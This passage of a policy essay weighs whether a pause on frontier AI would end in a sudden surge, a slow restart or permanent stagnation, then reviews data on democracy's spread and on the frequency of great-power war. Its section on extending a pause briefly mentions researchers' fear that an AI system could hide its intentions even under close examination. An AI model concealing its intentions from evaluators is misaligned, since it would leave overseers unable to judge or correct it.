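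Gan's equation also gives an estimate of how slow a restart might be. If there were no overhang and compute doubled only every two years after the pause, roughly in line with Moore's law, the takeoff would last about 26 months instead of 18. If companies had also cut their research compute by nine-tenths, it would last a little over five years. (Again, these calculations are not Gan's.) So even a harsh winter might delay the takeoff by years rather than generations, at least if AI could already automate much of the research when the winter began.

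A much smaller test came in 2026. In August, *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* (Siegler, 2026) said the frontier looked "sort of paused", although no company had formally agreed to stop. The White House was planning to vet new models, and AI executives had endorsed a common standards body. Siegler compared the situation to a caution flag in a motor race, when drivers slow down and may not overtake. By mid-November, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had all released new models, according to *AI #195*. Releases had slowed over the summer, but funding and research had continued, and companies had never stopped developing models internally.

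Ma (2026) reported in *An AI slowdown that takes some air out of the exuberance* that a Wall Street veteran thinks a slowdown could extend the AI boom. But a slightly cooler market is very different from a legal halt. The winter argument is strongest if a pause begins during a crash, when lenders are already trying to withdraw.

### Could a temporary pause become permanent?

Barnett worried about a pause that nobody ends. In 2023 he estimated a 10% to 50% chance that society would impose legal limits that delayed advanced AI by more than ten years and had no predictable end date. He described three ways this could happen:

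1. Governments write an open-ended ban into law because they fear AI in general, as many people fear human cloning.
2. They begin with a temporary pause and keep extending it. Barnett's example is Germany's three-month reactor moratorium.
3. They allow AI development in principle but regulate it so strictly that hardly anyone can do it. American nuclear power is his example, since companies may legally build reactors but capacity has stayed nearly flat since 1990.

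Barnett expects a temporary pause to be extended by default, because nobody knows how to prove that a new AI system is safe. Many researchers fear that a system could hide its intentions even under close examination. If governments demanded proof before lifting the pause, Barnett doubts that companies could provide it within decades. Other groups could also push to keep the pause, including workers afraid for their jobs and people who liked things as they were.

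Extension would be less automatic under conditions weaker than proof, such as Plan A's test of trust or Finke's technical milestones. But some people who want a pause would be glad to see it last. Some of the plans that Alexander groups under a global pause would "fortify" it so that it could continue indefinitely.

Barnett also thinks an overhang could prevent a restart. As chips accumulated, people would see that capability might jump almost overnight when the pause ended. They might then renew the pause, which would make the eventual jump larger and the next renewal easier to defend. This feedback is the main link between the fear of a surge and the fear of stagnation.

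Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, is more pessimistic. He argues that when societies have feared a big change, they have typically blocked it indefinitely rather than slowed it for a while. His classic example is also nuclear energy, though it is imperfect because the United States still runs more than ninety reactors and China keeps building new ones. Hanson answers that nuclear energy's potential was vastly larger.

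A global AI pause might be harder to escape than limits on nuclear power in one respect. When one country gives up a technology, its citizens can see what happens in countries that don't. If every capable country stopped developing AI, nobody could point to a neighbour with better medicine or faster growth. However, many other technologies could generate electricity in place of nuclear power, whereas AI that could do the work of the best human scientists has no obvious substitute.

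Powerful people can also get restrictions removed long before most voters care. Britain once required a man with a red flag to walk in front of steam-powered road vehicles, a law that some AI investors now compare to AI regulation. John Quiggin explains in *The red flag (not that one)* (2026) that Parliament dropped the flag in 1878, before Karl Benz built his first petrol car. Parliament repealed the remaining red flag laws in 1896, after wealthy owners and manufacturers had formed a small but effective lobby. England had at most a few dozen cars at the time.

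Britain replaced those laws with a speed limit that rich drivers largely ignored, then abolished speed limits for cars in 1931. In 1934 cars killed more than 7,000 people, most of them pedestrians and cyclists. The following year Parliament introduced a limit of 30 miles per hour in built-up areas, the police enforced it, and road deaths fell by more than 10% in the limit's first year. AI development might likewise pause, restart carelessly and then face new limits after people are hurt. American policy on gain-of-function research has already gone from a halt to a restart and back to a halt.

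Grace finds the fear of permanent stagnation slightly crazy, though she says she may be missing something. She compares it to being on fire and not wanting the fire put out, in case you can never get warm again. In her view, people who worry about this treat the present generation as much more capable than all later ones, and would accept huge risks now so that their descendants could not make the wrong choice.

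That is a good argument against "never", but it leaves out reasons a society might fail to build a technology it wants. A majority could want to resume but be unable to change a treaty that required everyone's consent. The society could also lose some of the necessary skills, although published research and working models would preserve many of them.

Barnett's economic arguments support Grace's view more than his forecast does. He notes that the price of computation has halved every two to three years since 1945. Even if a ban made computer hardware eleven times as expensive, progress might bring the price back down within about a decade. He also thinks developers could eventually train human-level AI with only about 10^24 FLOP, which cost roughly $1 million in 2023. That is also the upper limit in Scher and colleagues' draft treaty. If he is right, more and more people would become able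 to break the pause.

Barnett compares the problem to tax havens, which survive because a small country can profit by not cooperating with the others, and AI would offer much larger profits. He concludes that a pause lasting more than a few decades would probably need a world government with the powers of a police state. This is an argument against wanting such a pause, but it also makes an accidental one seem less likely, because people would have to work constantly, and probably harder each decade, to prevent AI development from resuming.

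Grace and Barnett are partly talking about different lengths of time. A pause planned for two years that lasted fifteen could meet Barnett's definition, and Grace could still be right that development would resume. The difference between a fifteen-year pause and a permanent one might matter little to someone who was seriously ill when it began.

### What each forecast takes for granted

Most of the disagreement comes from assumptions that these writers don't spell out.

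| Forecast | Incentives | Public opinion | Vested interests | Rivalry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surge | A short lead is worth a lot | Fear of a rival outweighs fear of AI | AI companies keep their staff and push to resume | At least one rival is ready to race |
| Slow restart | Investors need momentum | Matters less than the mood of the market | Lenders and chipmakers have moved on | Too weak for governments to fill the funding gap |
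| No restart | Officials get more blame for accidents than for lost benefits | Fear lasts | Regulators and threatened workers defend the pause | One power or bloc can stop everyone else |
| Restart after a long delay | The benefits stay attractive | Later generations judge for themselves | No group can hold out forever | Speeds things up but isn't essential |

Public opinion has recently moved towards restraint. *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire* (Lambert, 2026) describes how Jacob Coxon, a researcher, left his job over safety in September and set off a far wider argument about human extinction than earlier warnings had. Lambert thinks the Hugging Face incident and AI's recent breakthroughs in mathematics had made the public ready to listen. Fear that arrives this quickly could help start a pause, but it is much less clear whether it would last through ten quiet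 years with no stronger models to fear.

Companies and their allies are already pushing against restraint. In *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, Johnston (2026) found industry insiders and political groups promoting the claim that warnings about AI are a paid influence campaign. Johnston acknowledges that well-funded groups also spread the warnings. Britain's motor lobby got its way when the country had only a few dozen cars, whereas AI companies would still have customers during a pause, and so money to spend on lobbying.

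AI companies might not all lobby for a restart. A pause would protect whichever company had the best model at the start, since no competitor could train a better one. After several years of easy profits and lower research costs, that company might want the pause to continue. Barnett's list of people who could prolong a pause should probably include some AI companies.

Rivalry is the strongest reason to doubt that a pause would become permanent by accident. The United States, China and every country that later became capable of frontier development would have to stay uninterested in it, or stay convinced that the others were complying. Even Lifland would resume development if China seemed determined to race. But in the unipolar world that Matolcsi expects, the dominant power could stop everyone else, so it would have no rival to fear and could keep a pause for as long as it liked. His default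 of restarting after 100 years makes more sense in that world than in today's.

### Different fears, different safeguards

To prevent a surge, governments need to limit the compute companies can use on the first day after the pause. They could cap its growth from the beginning, then release it for research in steps. Waiting periods between models would spread out the remaining progress, and steady funding for safety research would make each step less dangerous. Inspectors would have to stay after the pause ended, because a company could easily exceed its share once everyone was training again.

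Preventing stagnation requires almost the opposite measures. The agreement would need a review date, conditions that developers could realistically meet, and a voting rule that stopped any one country from blocking a restart forever. Keeping skilled researchers in the field would also help, although it would make a surge easier. In the company pause that Irving describes, staff move to alignment and product work, so they could return to training models if the company resumed.

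Other measures also reduce one problem but worsen the other. Dismantling chip factories, as one version of Plan S would, almost rules out a sudden surge but makes a very long stop more likely. A fixed end date protects against stagnation but lets every company know when to have its chips ready. Allowing enough new chips for compute to double every two years would be a compromise. It would preserve some of the chip industry, and in the example above the takeoff after a five-year pause would last about ten months instead of one.

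Carlsmith distinguishes "red-lighting", which means halting further progress, from "green-lighting", which means approving more of it once the necessary safety work is done. An agreement that can only red-light risks either a sudden restart or a permanent halt, because companies have no legal way to move forward until the limits collapse or somebody repeals them. One that can also green-light could let development resume in small steps.

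Green-lighting is much harder to set up. Carlsmith expects that countries would have to share algorithms and other secrets to evaluate one another's systems, and they might refuse. He also worries that a joint body with this authority could concentrate power over AI. Governments could start with a halt and work out an approval process later, but if some development continued despite the halt, they might need that process very soon.

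If governments can't build everything at once, they should probably start with the limit on compute. Chips would accumulate from the first day of the pause, and governments would find it hard to take them from companies that had paid for them and promised them to customers. Stagnation would take many years to set in, so governments could still correct for it at a five-year review. A limit on compute would also weaken one of Barnett's reasons for expecting endless extensions, because voters who didn't expect a sudden jump in capability would have less reason to fear a restart.

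## Is the world becoming more democratic?

The value of a five-year review of a pause would depend on the quality of the governments that carried it out. Matolcsi's case for waiting assumes that later governments will be wiser than today's, and one partial test of this is whether more countries have become democracies. Far more countries are democracies now than a century ago, but democracy has declined over the past ten to twenty years, including in the United States, which would have to take part in any serious pause.

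### How to measure democracy

V-Dem (Varieties of Democracy), a project based at the University of Gothenburg in Sweden, relies on expert judgement. More than 4,200 scholars and other specialists have helped it rate features of politics such as press censorship, and researchers combine many of the ratings into indices that run from 0 to 1. *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) mostly uses V-Dem's Liberal Democracy Index, which covers the quality of elections, the freedoms they depend on, the rule of law, and whether courts and parliament can restrain the government.

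In *Freedom in the World 2026* (2026), Freedom House, an American organisation that campaigns for democracy, scores each country out of 100 and labels it Free, Partly Free or Not Free. A country can earn up to four points on each of 25 indicators of political rights and civil liberties.

A simpler approach is to classify each country as either a democracy or not. *The rise of electoral democracy* (Herre, Ortiz-Ospina and Rodés-Guirao, 2026), an article for the statistics website Our World in Data, does this using the Lexical Index of Electoral Democracy. The index counts a country as a democracy only if voters elect both the government and parliament, almost all adults can vote, and an opposition can compete in elections not decided by fraud or intimidation.

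Yes-or-no counts of democracies are easy to follow over long periods, but they miss gradual erosion and then jump when a country crosses the line between democracy and autocracy. Many countries are close to that line, so the counts are also uncertain. Nord and colleagues' best estimate for the end of 2025 is 87 democracies and 92 autocracies, but they think there could be anywhere from 74 to 95 democracies. Scores avoid this problem, though the standard for a good score has changed over time. Our World in Data points out that a V-Dem score of 0.11 made Denmark one of the most democratic countries in 1789 and the United Arab Emirates one of the least democratic in 2023.

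Results also depend on whether researchers count countries or people. Tunisia's move to democracy in 2012 gave political rights to 11 million people, while India's in the 1950s gave them to almost 400 million, according to Our World in Data's *200 years ago, everyone lacked democratic rights* (2021). India still greatly affects the totals. Since 2017, V-Dem has classed it as an electoral autocracy, a country that holds multi-party elections but lacks the freedoms that make them fair. Most other sources agree that India has become less democratic but still call it a democracy, according to Our World in Data's *Democracy*.

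This largely explains why Nord and colleagues find that only 26% of the world's people live in democracies, while Herre and colleagues find that nearly half do. The difference is about 1.8 billion people, and India has more than 1.4 billion. The Loop's *To what extent is democracy in decline worldwide?* attributes a sudden fall in one population measure in 2018 almost entirely to India. The same measure dipped in 1975, when Indira Gandhi declared a state of emergency, which ended two years later with an election she lost.

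### Up over a century, down over many decades

In *Democracy's Third Wave* (1991), the political scientist Samuel Huntington describes democracy as spreading in waves, each followed by a partial reversal. The first wave began in the 1820s and had produced about 29 democracies by 1926. A reversal had already begun in 1922, when Mussolini came to power in Italy, and by 1942 only 12 were left. The Allied victory in the Second World War started a second wave, which peaked at 36 democracies in 1962 before a second reversal cut the number to 30. The third wave began in 1974 with the fall of Portugal's dictatorship, and by 1990 it had roughly doubled the number of democracies.

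The Lexical Index is stricter about voting rights, so its early numbers are lower, but it shows the same collapse between the wars.

| Period | Number of democracies | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 1926 to 1942 | 29 → 12 | Huntington |
| Early 1930s to end of 1930s | 20 → 9 | Lexical Index |
| 1942 to 1962 | 12 → 36 | Huntington |
| 1962 to 1975 | 36 → 30 | Huntington |
| 1975 to 2025 | 36 → 87 | V-Dem |
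| 2015 to 2025 | 130 → 117 | Lexical Index |
| Early 1930s to 2025 | 20 → 117 | Lexical Index |

The definitions differ between rows, so the numbers are comparable only within a row. Even within the Lexical Index, the count fell by more than half during the 1930s, is now almost six times as high as at the start of that decade, and has fallen by a tenth since 2015. A government deciding how long to pause would draw a different lesson from each of these comparisons.

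The long rise looks less impressive as a share of countries. Huntington calculated that 45.3% of countries were democratic in 1922 and 45.4% in 1990, but Doorenspleet (2000) explains in *Reassessing the Three Waves of Democratization* why this comparison is misleading. Huntington sometimes counted countries where women could not vote, which inflates the early figure. The share also depends on how many countries exist. Between 1957 and 1972 the number of democracies rose from 30 to 37, but their share fell because many colonies became independent and most of them started out under authoritarian governments. Few of these new countries had moved from democracy to authoritarian rule, so Doorenspleet sees no clear second reversal, only years of fluctuation.

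She also separates countries that abandoned democracy from those that Germany conquered, such as Norway and the Netherlands, which restored it in 1945. By her count, only seven countries moved from democracy to authoritarian rule between 1924 and 1944, while three moved the other way. The interwar decline was therefore partly a result of war, and the danger of another war could matter as much to democracy's future as anything that happens inside democracies.

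### The decline since 2005

Freedom House found that global freedom fell in 2025 for the twentieth year in a row, declining in 54 countries and improving in 35. Coups, armed conflict, attacks on institutions by elected leaders and harsher repression by dictators caused most of the decline over those twenty years. Nord and colleagues found 44 countries becoming more autocratic, up from 12 in 2005, and 18 becoming more democratic, down from 27.

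How far democracy has fallen back worldwide depends on how countries are weighted. The table uses V-Dem's Liberal Democracy Index, and the 2025 values are calculated from the percentage falls that Nord and colleagues report.

| Weight given to each country | Peak | 2025 | Comparable to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 0.41 in 2012 | about 0.37 | 1995 |
| By population | 0.39 in 2003 | about 0.27 | 1978 |
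| By size of economy | 0.60 in 2000 | about 0.38 | Lowest in over 50 years |

The last row is probably the most relevant to an AI pause, because large economies build nearly all frontier AI. It also needs the most careful reading, because China's very low score counted for more as its economy grew. The average would therefore have fallen even if no country had become less democratic.

The United States accounts for much of the latest drop. For the first time in more than fifty years, V-Dem does not class it as a liberal democracy, and it puts the country's level of democracy back at its 1965 level, the year of the Voting Rights Act. V-Dem's score for Congress's ability to restrain the president fell by a third in a single year, to its lowest level in over a century. The quality of elections remained stable through the end of 2025.

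Freedom House is less alarmed and still rates the United States as Free. It took three points off the American score in 2025, leaving it at 81 out of 100, which it says is the country's lowest since the 100-point scale began in 2002. The score is 12 points lower than in 2005 and the same as South Africa's. The two organisations agree that American democracy has declined and on several causes, including a stronger presidency and more pressure on free speech. They disagree mostly about how large the decline has been.

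China's score stayed at 9. The two governments that matter most to a pause are therefore an autocracy that is not opening up and a democracy with weakening checks on its president.

### Do the experts see a decline that isn't there?

In *Measuring Democratic Backsliding* (2024), the political scientists Andrew Little and Anne Meng checked whether the recent decline also appears in facts that require little judgement, such as how often governing parties lose elections and whether leaders evade term limits. They found little evidence of a global decline over the previous decade. One possible explanation is that years of worrying news had made the experts more pessimistic, so they gave the same behaviour lower scores. Little and Meng accepted that backsliding might be happening in ways only experts can detect, but argued that the existing evidence did not justify claiming that it was happening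 on a large scale.

Carl Henrik Knutsen and colleagues at V-Dem replied the same year that supposedly objective indicators also involve judgement and cover only a small part of democracy. Such indicators would miss a story that a newspaper dropped out of fear, for example. They also tested whether V-Dem's experts had become harsher in their ratings over time and found little evidence of it.

More recent numbers support both sides. Herre and colleagues count the countries where an election has changed the government in the past 12 years. That number has grown slowly over the last two decades, reaching 111 out of 199 in 2025, which fits Little and Meng's view. (This measure reacts slowly, since a country that last changed its government in 2014 still counts in 2025.) But the number of countries with an elected parliament and government fell from 176 in 2016 to 165 in 2025, mainly because of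 civil wars and coups, and coups can be identified without a panel of experts.

If V-Dem's expert scores are right, the United States lost a great deal of liberal democracy in 2025 while its elections stayed about as fair as before. A measure based on who wins and loses elections would not have detected this loss. The global decline in democracy is probably real, but its exact size, and claims that the world is "back to 1978", depend heavily on expert scores and on India.

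### How often do established democracies fail?

Democracy rarely fails outright in rich countries with long experience of it. In *How Great Is the Current Danger to Democracy?* (2023), Daniel Treisman found that the share of countries that were democracies remained close to its all-time high. Most breakdowns have happened in poorer and younger democracies, and judging by past patterns, the risk for a country like the United States is very low. Adam Przeworski and Fernando Limongi reported in 1997 that no democracy had ever fallen in a country richer than Argentina was in 1975.

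Freedom House's ratings also suggest that established democracies tend to last. Of the 87 countries rated Free in 2005, 76 stayed Free throughout the next twenty years. At that rate of loss, about 0.7% a year, roughly three of today's 88 Free countries would lose the rating during a five-year pause. Partly Free countries were much less stable. Fewer than half kept that status, and 19 became Not Free, while only nine became Free and remained so. *Unraveling 20th-century political regime dynamics using the physics of diffusion* (2024), which analyses 172 countries from 1900 to 2021, likewise finds that regimes between democracy and autocracy change differently from both.

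However, a country can become much less democratic without failing in Treisman's sense. Hungary was in the European Union and richer than Argentina was in 1975, yet its Freedom House score fell from 93 to 65 in twenty years, and V-Dem now calls it an electoral autocracy. There have also been too few rich, long-established democracies for their record to be strong evidence about one whose institutions are changing as fast as America's.

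### Recovery or further decline?

Optimists can point out that both earlier declines were followed by larger gains. They can also point to 2023 surveys by the Pew Research Center, cited by Herre and colleagues, in which majorities in all 24 countries surveyed considered representative democracy a good way to govern, although many people were unhappy with how it worked. Nord and colleagues report that 70% of the autocracies that begin to democratise become democracies.

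Keeping democracy is harder than achieving it. Re: Russia, an analysis website, reports that 110 countries went through at least one period of democratisation between 1970 and 2024, but only 60 of them were democracies in 2024.

Rich democracies rarely fail, but rising income and education do not necessarily turn autocracies into democracies. Daron Acemoglu and colleagues found in *From Education to Democracy?* (2005) that countries whose populations became better educated were no more likely to become democratic as a result. China has become vastly richer and better educated since 1990 under the same ruling party.

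Huntington's analysis offers some support for pessimism. He warned that if a democratic great power turned authoritarian, others might follow, which he called reverse snowballing. He also thought democracy would lose appeal abroad if people came to see the United States as a failing power. In 2025, according to Freedom House, the American government cancelled most of its foreign aid programmes and stopped condemning fraudulent elections. European countries have also sharply cut their funding for democracy abroad. The current decline has lasted at least as long as either of the two reversals Huntington identified, the first of which ended only with a world war.

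Forecasters have a mixed record. In 1991 Huntington thought that many causes of the third wave were weak or exhausted, but Doorenspleet counted 34 countries that became democracies between 1990 and 1994. In 2000 she predicted that fluctuation without a clear trend was more likely than another reversal. The number of democracies has moved only modestly since its peak, as she predicted, though the population-weighted scores look much more like a reversal. Welzel (2017), in *A Tale of Culture-Bound Regime Evolution*, found backsliding only in societies where people placed less value on individual freedom and equality. But by 2025, six of the ten countries newly classed as becoming more autocratic were in Europe and North America, according to the University of Gothenburg's *Democratic backsliding reaches western democracies, with U.S. decline "unprecedented"*.

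*Quantifying the 'end of history' through a Bayesian Markov-chain approach* (Klimm, 2022) forecasts how democratic countries will be over the period when a pause might begin and end. It estimates from two centuries of data how often countries move between levels of democracy, and assumes those rates continue indefinitely. It projects that the share of autocracies will rise for about the next fifty years before falling, and that about 46% of countries will be full democracies in the long run. The direction has been right so far, since V-Dem counted 22 closed autocracies (those without meaningful multi-party elections) in 2019 and 35 in 2025. But a few years are a very short test, and extending the existing trend would have predicted the increase equally well.

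A simpler version of the calculation shows how slowly such a process works. If a share p of democracies fails each year and a share q of autocracies becomes democratic, the long-run share of democracies is:

q ÷ (p + q)

Suppose, for illustration, that 1% of democracies fail each year and 2% of autocracies democratise. Democracies would eventually make up two-thirds of all countries. Starting from half, they would reach about 52% after five years, 58% after twenty and 66% after a hundred. So even if the trend turned favourable tomorrow, the share of democracies would barely rise during a pause as long as Plan A's, whereas nearly all of the eventual rise would happen within Matolcsi's hundred years. Real changes also come in bursts, as in the early 1990s, so a short pause might coincide with a very good or very bad period.

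### Do democracies keep their promises?

More democracies might help a pause if democracies honour agreements better than other states do. The most relevant evidence comes from military alliances. In *Alliance Reliability in Times of War* (2003), Brett Ashley Leeds found that democracies were less likely than other states to break their alliance commitments when war came, but that great powers were more likely to. Erik Gartzke and Kristian Gleditsch argued in *Why Democracies May Actually Be Less Reliable Allies* (2004) that changing majorities make it harder for a democracy to keep an old promise that is burdensome.

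Leeds, Michaela Mattes and Jeremy Vogel tested that mechanism in *Interests, Institutions, and the Reliability of International Commitments* (2009). They found that an autocracy became more likely to break an alliance when a new leader with different supporters took power, but they found no such effect in democracies. This gives more reason to expect a pause to survive an American election than a change of leader in Beijing.

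Courts may matter more than elections in getting countries to keep their international promises. Beth Simmons's *International Law and State Behavior* (2000) examines promises to the International Monetary Fund not to restrict payments abroad. Countries with a strong rule of law kept these promises better, but competitive politics alone did not seem to help. If the same holds for AI, the recent erosion of checks and balances in the United States hurts the prospects for a pause more than the stability of its elections helps them.

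All of these studies share a weakness. Governments tend to sign agreements they already intend to keep, so a good record may reflect how carefully democracies choose their promises. An AI pause would require unusually large sacrifices, and the studies provide little evidence of how any government would behave under that much pressure.

A democracy can also leave an agreement legally, which would end a pause as surely as cheating would. The United States joined the Paris climate agreement in 2016, left in 2020, rejoined in 2021 and left again in January 2026, with each reversal following a change of president. The Senate had never approved the agreement as a treaty, which made it easier to leave. A pause that rested only on a president's signature would be similarly easy to abandon. A treaty would need the support of two-thirds of the Senate, so it might never take effect.

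Democracy could make cheating easier to detect, because a secret project is more likely to leak in a country with a free press, independent courts and an active opposition. In Gan's model, a better chance of detection directly extends how long both countries would keep a pause. The advantage is limited, since the United States kept the Manhattan Project largely secret from Congress. It also shrinks if employees are afraid to speak, and V-Dem finds that freedom of expression is the part of democracy that has suffered most worldwide.

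### Would voters want a pause?

In a 2025 Gallup survey, 80% of Americans wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if development slowed. But people who support these rules may not want development to stop altogether, and they may care more about prices or immigration at the next election. President Trump won office on a platform that included faster AI development, and he still opposes a slowdown.

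Voters elsewhere may be keener on AI than their governments. In a 2024 Ipsos survey, 83% of respondents in China thought AI products and services did more good than harm, compared with 39% in the United States. The Chinese sample was more urban and educated than the country as a whole, respondents may have answered carefully under an authoritarian government, and the question was about everyday products, not superintelligence. Still, the survey gives no reason to think a more democratic China would be more cautious. Its leaders might face public pressure to deliver AI's benefits sooner, whereas the Communist Party has its own reason to fear a technology that could threaten its rule.

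Elections could therefore work for or against a pause. After a serious accident, voters might force a reluctant government to pause, or keep a pause going long after experts thought it safe to resume. After several quiet years, they might elect someone who promised to end it. Democracy also gives voters a way to remove leaders who get the decision badly wrong, but this works only if the mistake leaves enough time for another election.

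## Is war between great powers becoming less likely?

Matolcsi's argument for waiting also depends on war between great powers becoming less likely, because voters can undo many bad decisions at the next election but not a war between nuclear powers. Great powers have avoided a world war since 1945, but that record is still too short to show that the danger has fallen permanently. How often great powers fight, how deadly wars become and how hostile governments currently are also may not rise and fall together.

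### The long peace

In the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries, Europe's great powers fought one another in most years. The last all-out war between great powers ended in 1945. Chinese and American troops fought in Korea from 1950 to 1953, though many scholars don't count China as a great power that early. Whether it began in 1945 or 1953, the current peace has lasted much longer than the 39 years between Waterloo and the Crimean War, or the 43 years between the Franco-Prussian War and the First World War. The historian John Lewis Gaddis called it the "long peace." The term refers only to the absence of direct war between great powers. Both superpowers fought smaller countries and armed each other's enemies throughout the Cold War.

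The psychologist Steven Pinker used the long peace as evidence in *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011), which argues that almost every kind of violence has declined. He credits stronger governments, trade, education and wider sympathy for strangers, among other causes. If he is right, war should keep getting rarer as long as those causes persist, which is roughly what Matolcsi's argument depends on.

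### Could it be luck?

Aaron Clauset, a computer scientist, tested whether the long peace could have happened by chance. He first published his method in 2018 and explains it in *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (Clauset 2019). His data cover the 95 wars between states that began from 1823 to 2003 and killed at least 1,000 people in battle. On average, one began every 1.91 years.

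He started from a model that Lewis Fry Richardson, a British pioneer of weather forecasting, had proposed in the mid-twentieth century. In this model wars begin at random, at a rate that never changes, and their sizes follow a power law. For wars with more than about 7,000 battle deaths, Clauset's estimate implies:

chance that a war kills at least x people ∝ x^(−0.53)

A war ten times as deadly as another is only about 3.4 times as rare. If the heights of Americans followed a similar power law but kept today's average, 180 million people would be 17 centimetres tall and one would be as tall as the Empire State Building. Someone walking past them in random order could meet thousands of tiny people in a row and wrongly conclude that Americans were shrinking.

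To see how often such a run occurs with wars, Clauset simulated many histories, keeping the real starting dates and giving each war a size drawn at random from the 95 real ones. The danger never changes in these histories, so any quiet period in them is luck. He then looked at large wars, meaning the deadliest quarter, with at least 26,625 battle deaths.

| Period | Large wars | Average gap | Chance that a simulated history contains a run at least this extreme |
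|---|---|---|---|
| 1823–1939 | 19 | 6.2 years | Not tested |
| 1914–1939 | 10 | 2.7 years | 11% |
| 1940–2003 | 5 | 12.8 years | 62% |

A peace like the one after 1940 appears in most of the simulated histories. Clauset then extended the simulations beyond 2003 and found that the real pattern of one large war every 12.8 years would have to continue for about another hundred years before 95% of the simulations had more large wars than that. Having no large wars anywhere after 2003 would have shortened this period by only a few decades, and Russia's invasion of Ukraine has already ruled out that scenario.

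Large wars became about half as frequent after 1940, but Clauset's test would need roughly 160 years of data to tell such a change from chance. Its failure to detect one therefore gives little reason to doubt that the change was real. Clauset says that the danger may have fallen, but not dramatically. His data also combine all interstate wars, so the totals might hardly have changed if great powers had stopped fighting each other while smaller states fought more.

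### Statisticians who do see a change

Nygård, Hjort and Cunen (2020), in *Statistical sightings of better angels*, modelled the full range of battle deaths instead of concentrating on the largest wars. They found that wars probably became less deadly after the Second World War, most likely in 1950. The University of Oslo published a reply to Clauset that used the same data and also reached partly different conclusions. *Changepoint analysis of historical battle deaths* (2019) finds changes around 1910 and 1950, on either side of the world wars, and others around the 1830s and 1994. That pattern would fit an unusually violent forty years followed by a return to something more normal better than it would fit steady moral progress.

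Part of the disagreement is about whether to count deaths or deaths per person. The world had about 2.3 billion people in 1940 and 6.4 billion in 2003, so the same number of war deaths would be about a third as many per person in 2003. Clauset objects that dividing by world population makes almost any record of war seem to improve. He says it also implies that a war in Yemen should get deadlier if Canada's population doubles. Deaths per person are the right measure of one person's risk of dying in a war, but a weaker measure of whether governments have become more peaceful.

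Pasquale Cirillo and Nassim Taleb examine the largest possible wars in *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts* (2015). No war can kill more people than are alive, so the true average death toll must be finite. But it could be far above the average for past wars, because the worst possible war has not happened.

### Braumoeller's case against decline

The political scientist Bear Braumoeller asked how readily states start conflicts, which is closer to what Matolcsi means by a wiser world. According to a handout by the philosopher Andreas Mogensen, Braumoeller counted conflicts relative to the number of pairs of states that could realistically fight each other. Without this adjustment, the growing number of countries would distort the result by adding pairs like Bolivia and Botswana, whose peace is not a sign of restraint.

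Excluding the jumps during the world wars, the typical rate at which states started conflicts quadrupled between 1815 and the end of the Cold War, then fell by more than half, according to a passage by Bear Braumoeller quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Frequency of conflict initiation worldwide* (2019). His research group concludes on its page *Trends in International Warfare* that extremely lethal wars are as likely now as in the 1930s. Braumoeller told Ohio State University's Mershon Center that the process of escalation behind both world wars still exists and has not changed.

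The decline after the Cold War is hard to reconcile with that last remark. Supporters of Pinker could also reply that many of the conflicts Braumoeller counted were minor clashes, and that a world with more border skirmishes and no great-power wars would be an improvement. But Williams's teaching text *Is War Less Deadly?*, which includes a simpler version of Braumoeller's analysis, also finds that recent decades have been about as warlike as the historical average.

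Braumoeller (2019), in *Only the dead*, attributes the rises and falls in war to international orders, which are shared expectations that let countries work together. His examples include the Concert of Europe after Napoleon and the Western order after 1945. According to a review in Law & Liberty, he also points out that the Enlightenment produced many ideas that people went to war for. If orders matter more than humanitarian values, peace can last for decades and then fail quickly, as the Concert did. Peace would also depend much more on what governments build and maintain during a pause than on how much time passes.

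### The latest conflict figures

Recent data offer little support for a general decline in armed conflict. *UCDP* (2026), from Uppsala University's conflict data programme, counted 65 conflicts involving at least one state in 2025, up from 61 in 2024 (*UCDP*, 2025) and the most since its records began in 1946. A conflict needs only 25 battle deaths in a year to be counted. Thirteen of the 65 reached 1,000, the programme's threshold for a war, which was the highest number since 1992.

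The number of conflicts between states rose from two in 2023 to eight in 2025, also a record. PRIO, a peace research institute in Oslo, lists fighting between India and Pakistan, between Thailand and Cambodia, and between Afghanistan and Pakistan, as well as several clashes around Israel, Iran and Yemen that involved the United States. In *Conflict trends*, Rustad (2026) notes that several dormant border disputes had turned violent.

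Organised violence killed about 244,600 people in 2025, at least 94,700 of them in the war between Russia and Ukraine. Massacres in Sudan helped push deaths from attacks on civilians to their highest level since 1994. But these totals come from a world with about three times as many countries and more than three times as many people as in 1946. None of the eight conflicts was a war between two great powers, so what Gaddis called the long peace continued through the most conflict-ridden year on record.

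### The United States and China in late 2026

The United States and China, the two countries that matter most to an AI pause, have calmer relations than their rivalry would suggest. Xi and Trump met in Beijing in May, Washington in September and Shenzhen in November, and planned a fourth meeting at the G20 summit in Miami in December. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that the earlier meetings produced a framework for cutting tariffs on $30 billion of trade and a joint Board of Trade, which first met on 13 November. In Shenzhen, the two leaders agreed to draw up an action plan for a "constructive China-U.S. relationship of strategic stability", according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026).

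The calm could be brief. AsiaOne's *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026) reports that the trade truce expires on 10 January and that a US rule further restricting China's access to advanced AI chips took effect on the day of the Shenzhen meeting. A former Chinese official told Reuters, which wrote the article, that Beijing had learned to fulfil its promises step by step, which keeps some leverage in reserve. Trump told Xi that "we are never going to have a problem" as long as they were both in charge. But Trump's term ends in January 2029, the year Plan A's deal would begin.

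Taiwan remains the most likely cause of a war. China regards the island as its own territory, and the United States sells it weapons. In Shenzhen, Xi urged Trump to do the right thing on Taiwan. According to the Chinese account in Outlook India's *Trump Xi Taiwan* (2026), Trump replied that the United States does not support Taiwanese independence. The dispute has already damaged arms control. The Arms Control Association reports that the two countries last held formal nuclear talks in November 2023, and that China declined to continue them because of US arms transfers to Taiwan. This year officials met only quietly, on the sidelines of larger gatherings, to discuss American allegations that China had resumed nuclear testing.

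The US and Chinese governments agreed in September to hold regular talks on AI and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. The White House calls the talks the Super Intelligence Dialogue because Trump dislikes the term AI, while the Chinese text calls them the AI Dialogue, according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that the two governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications.

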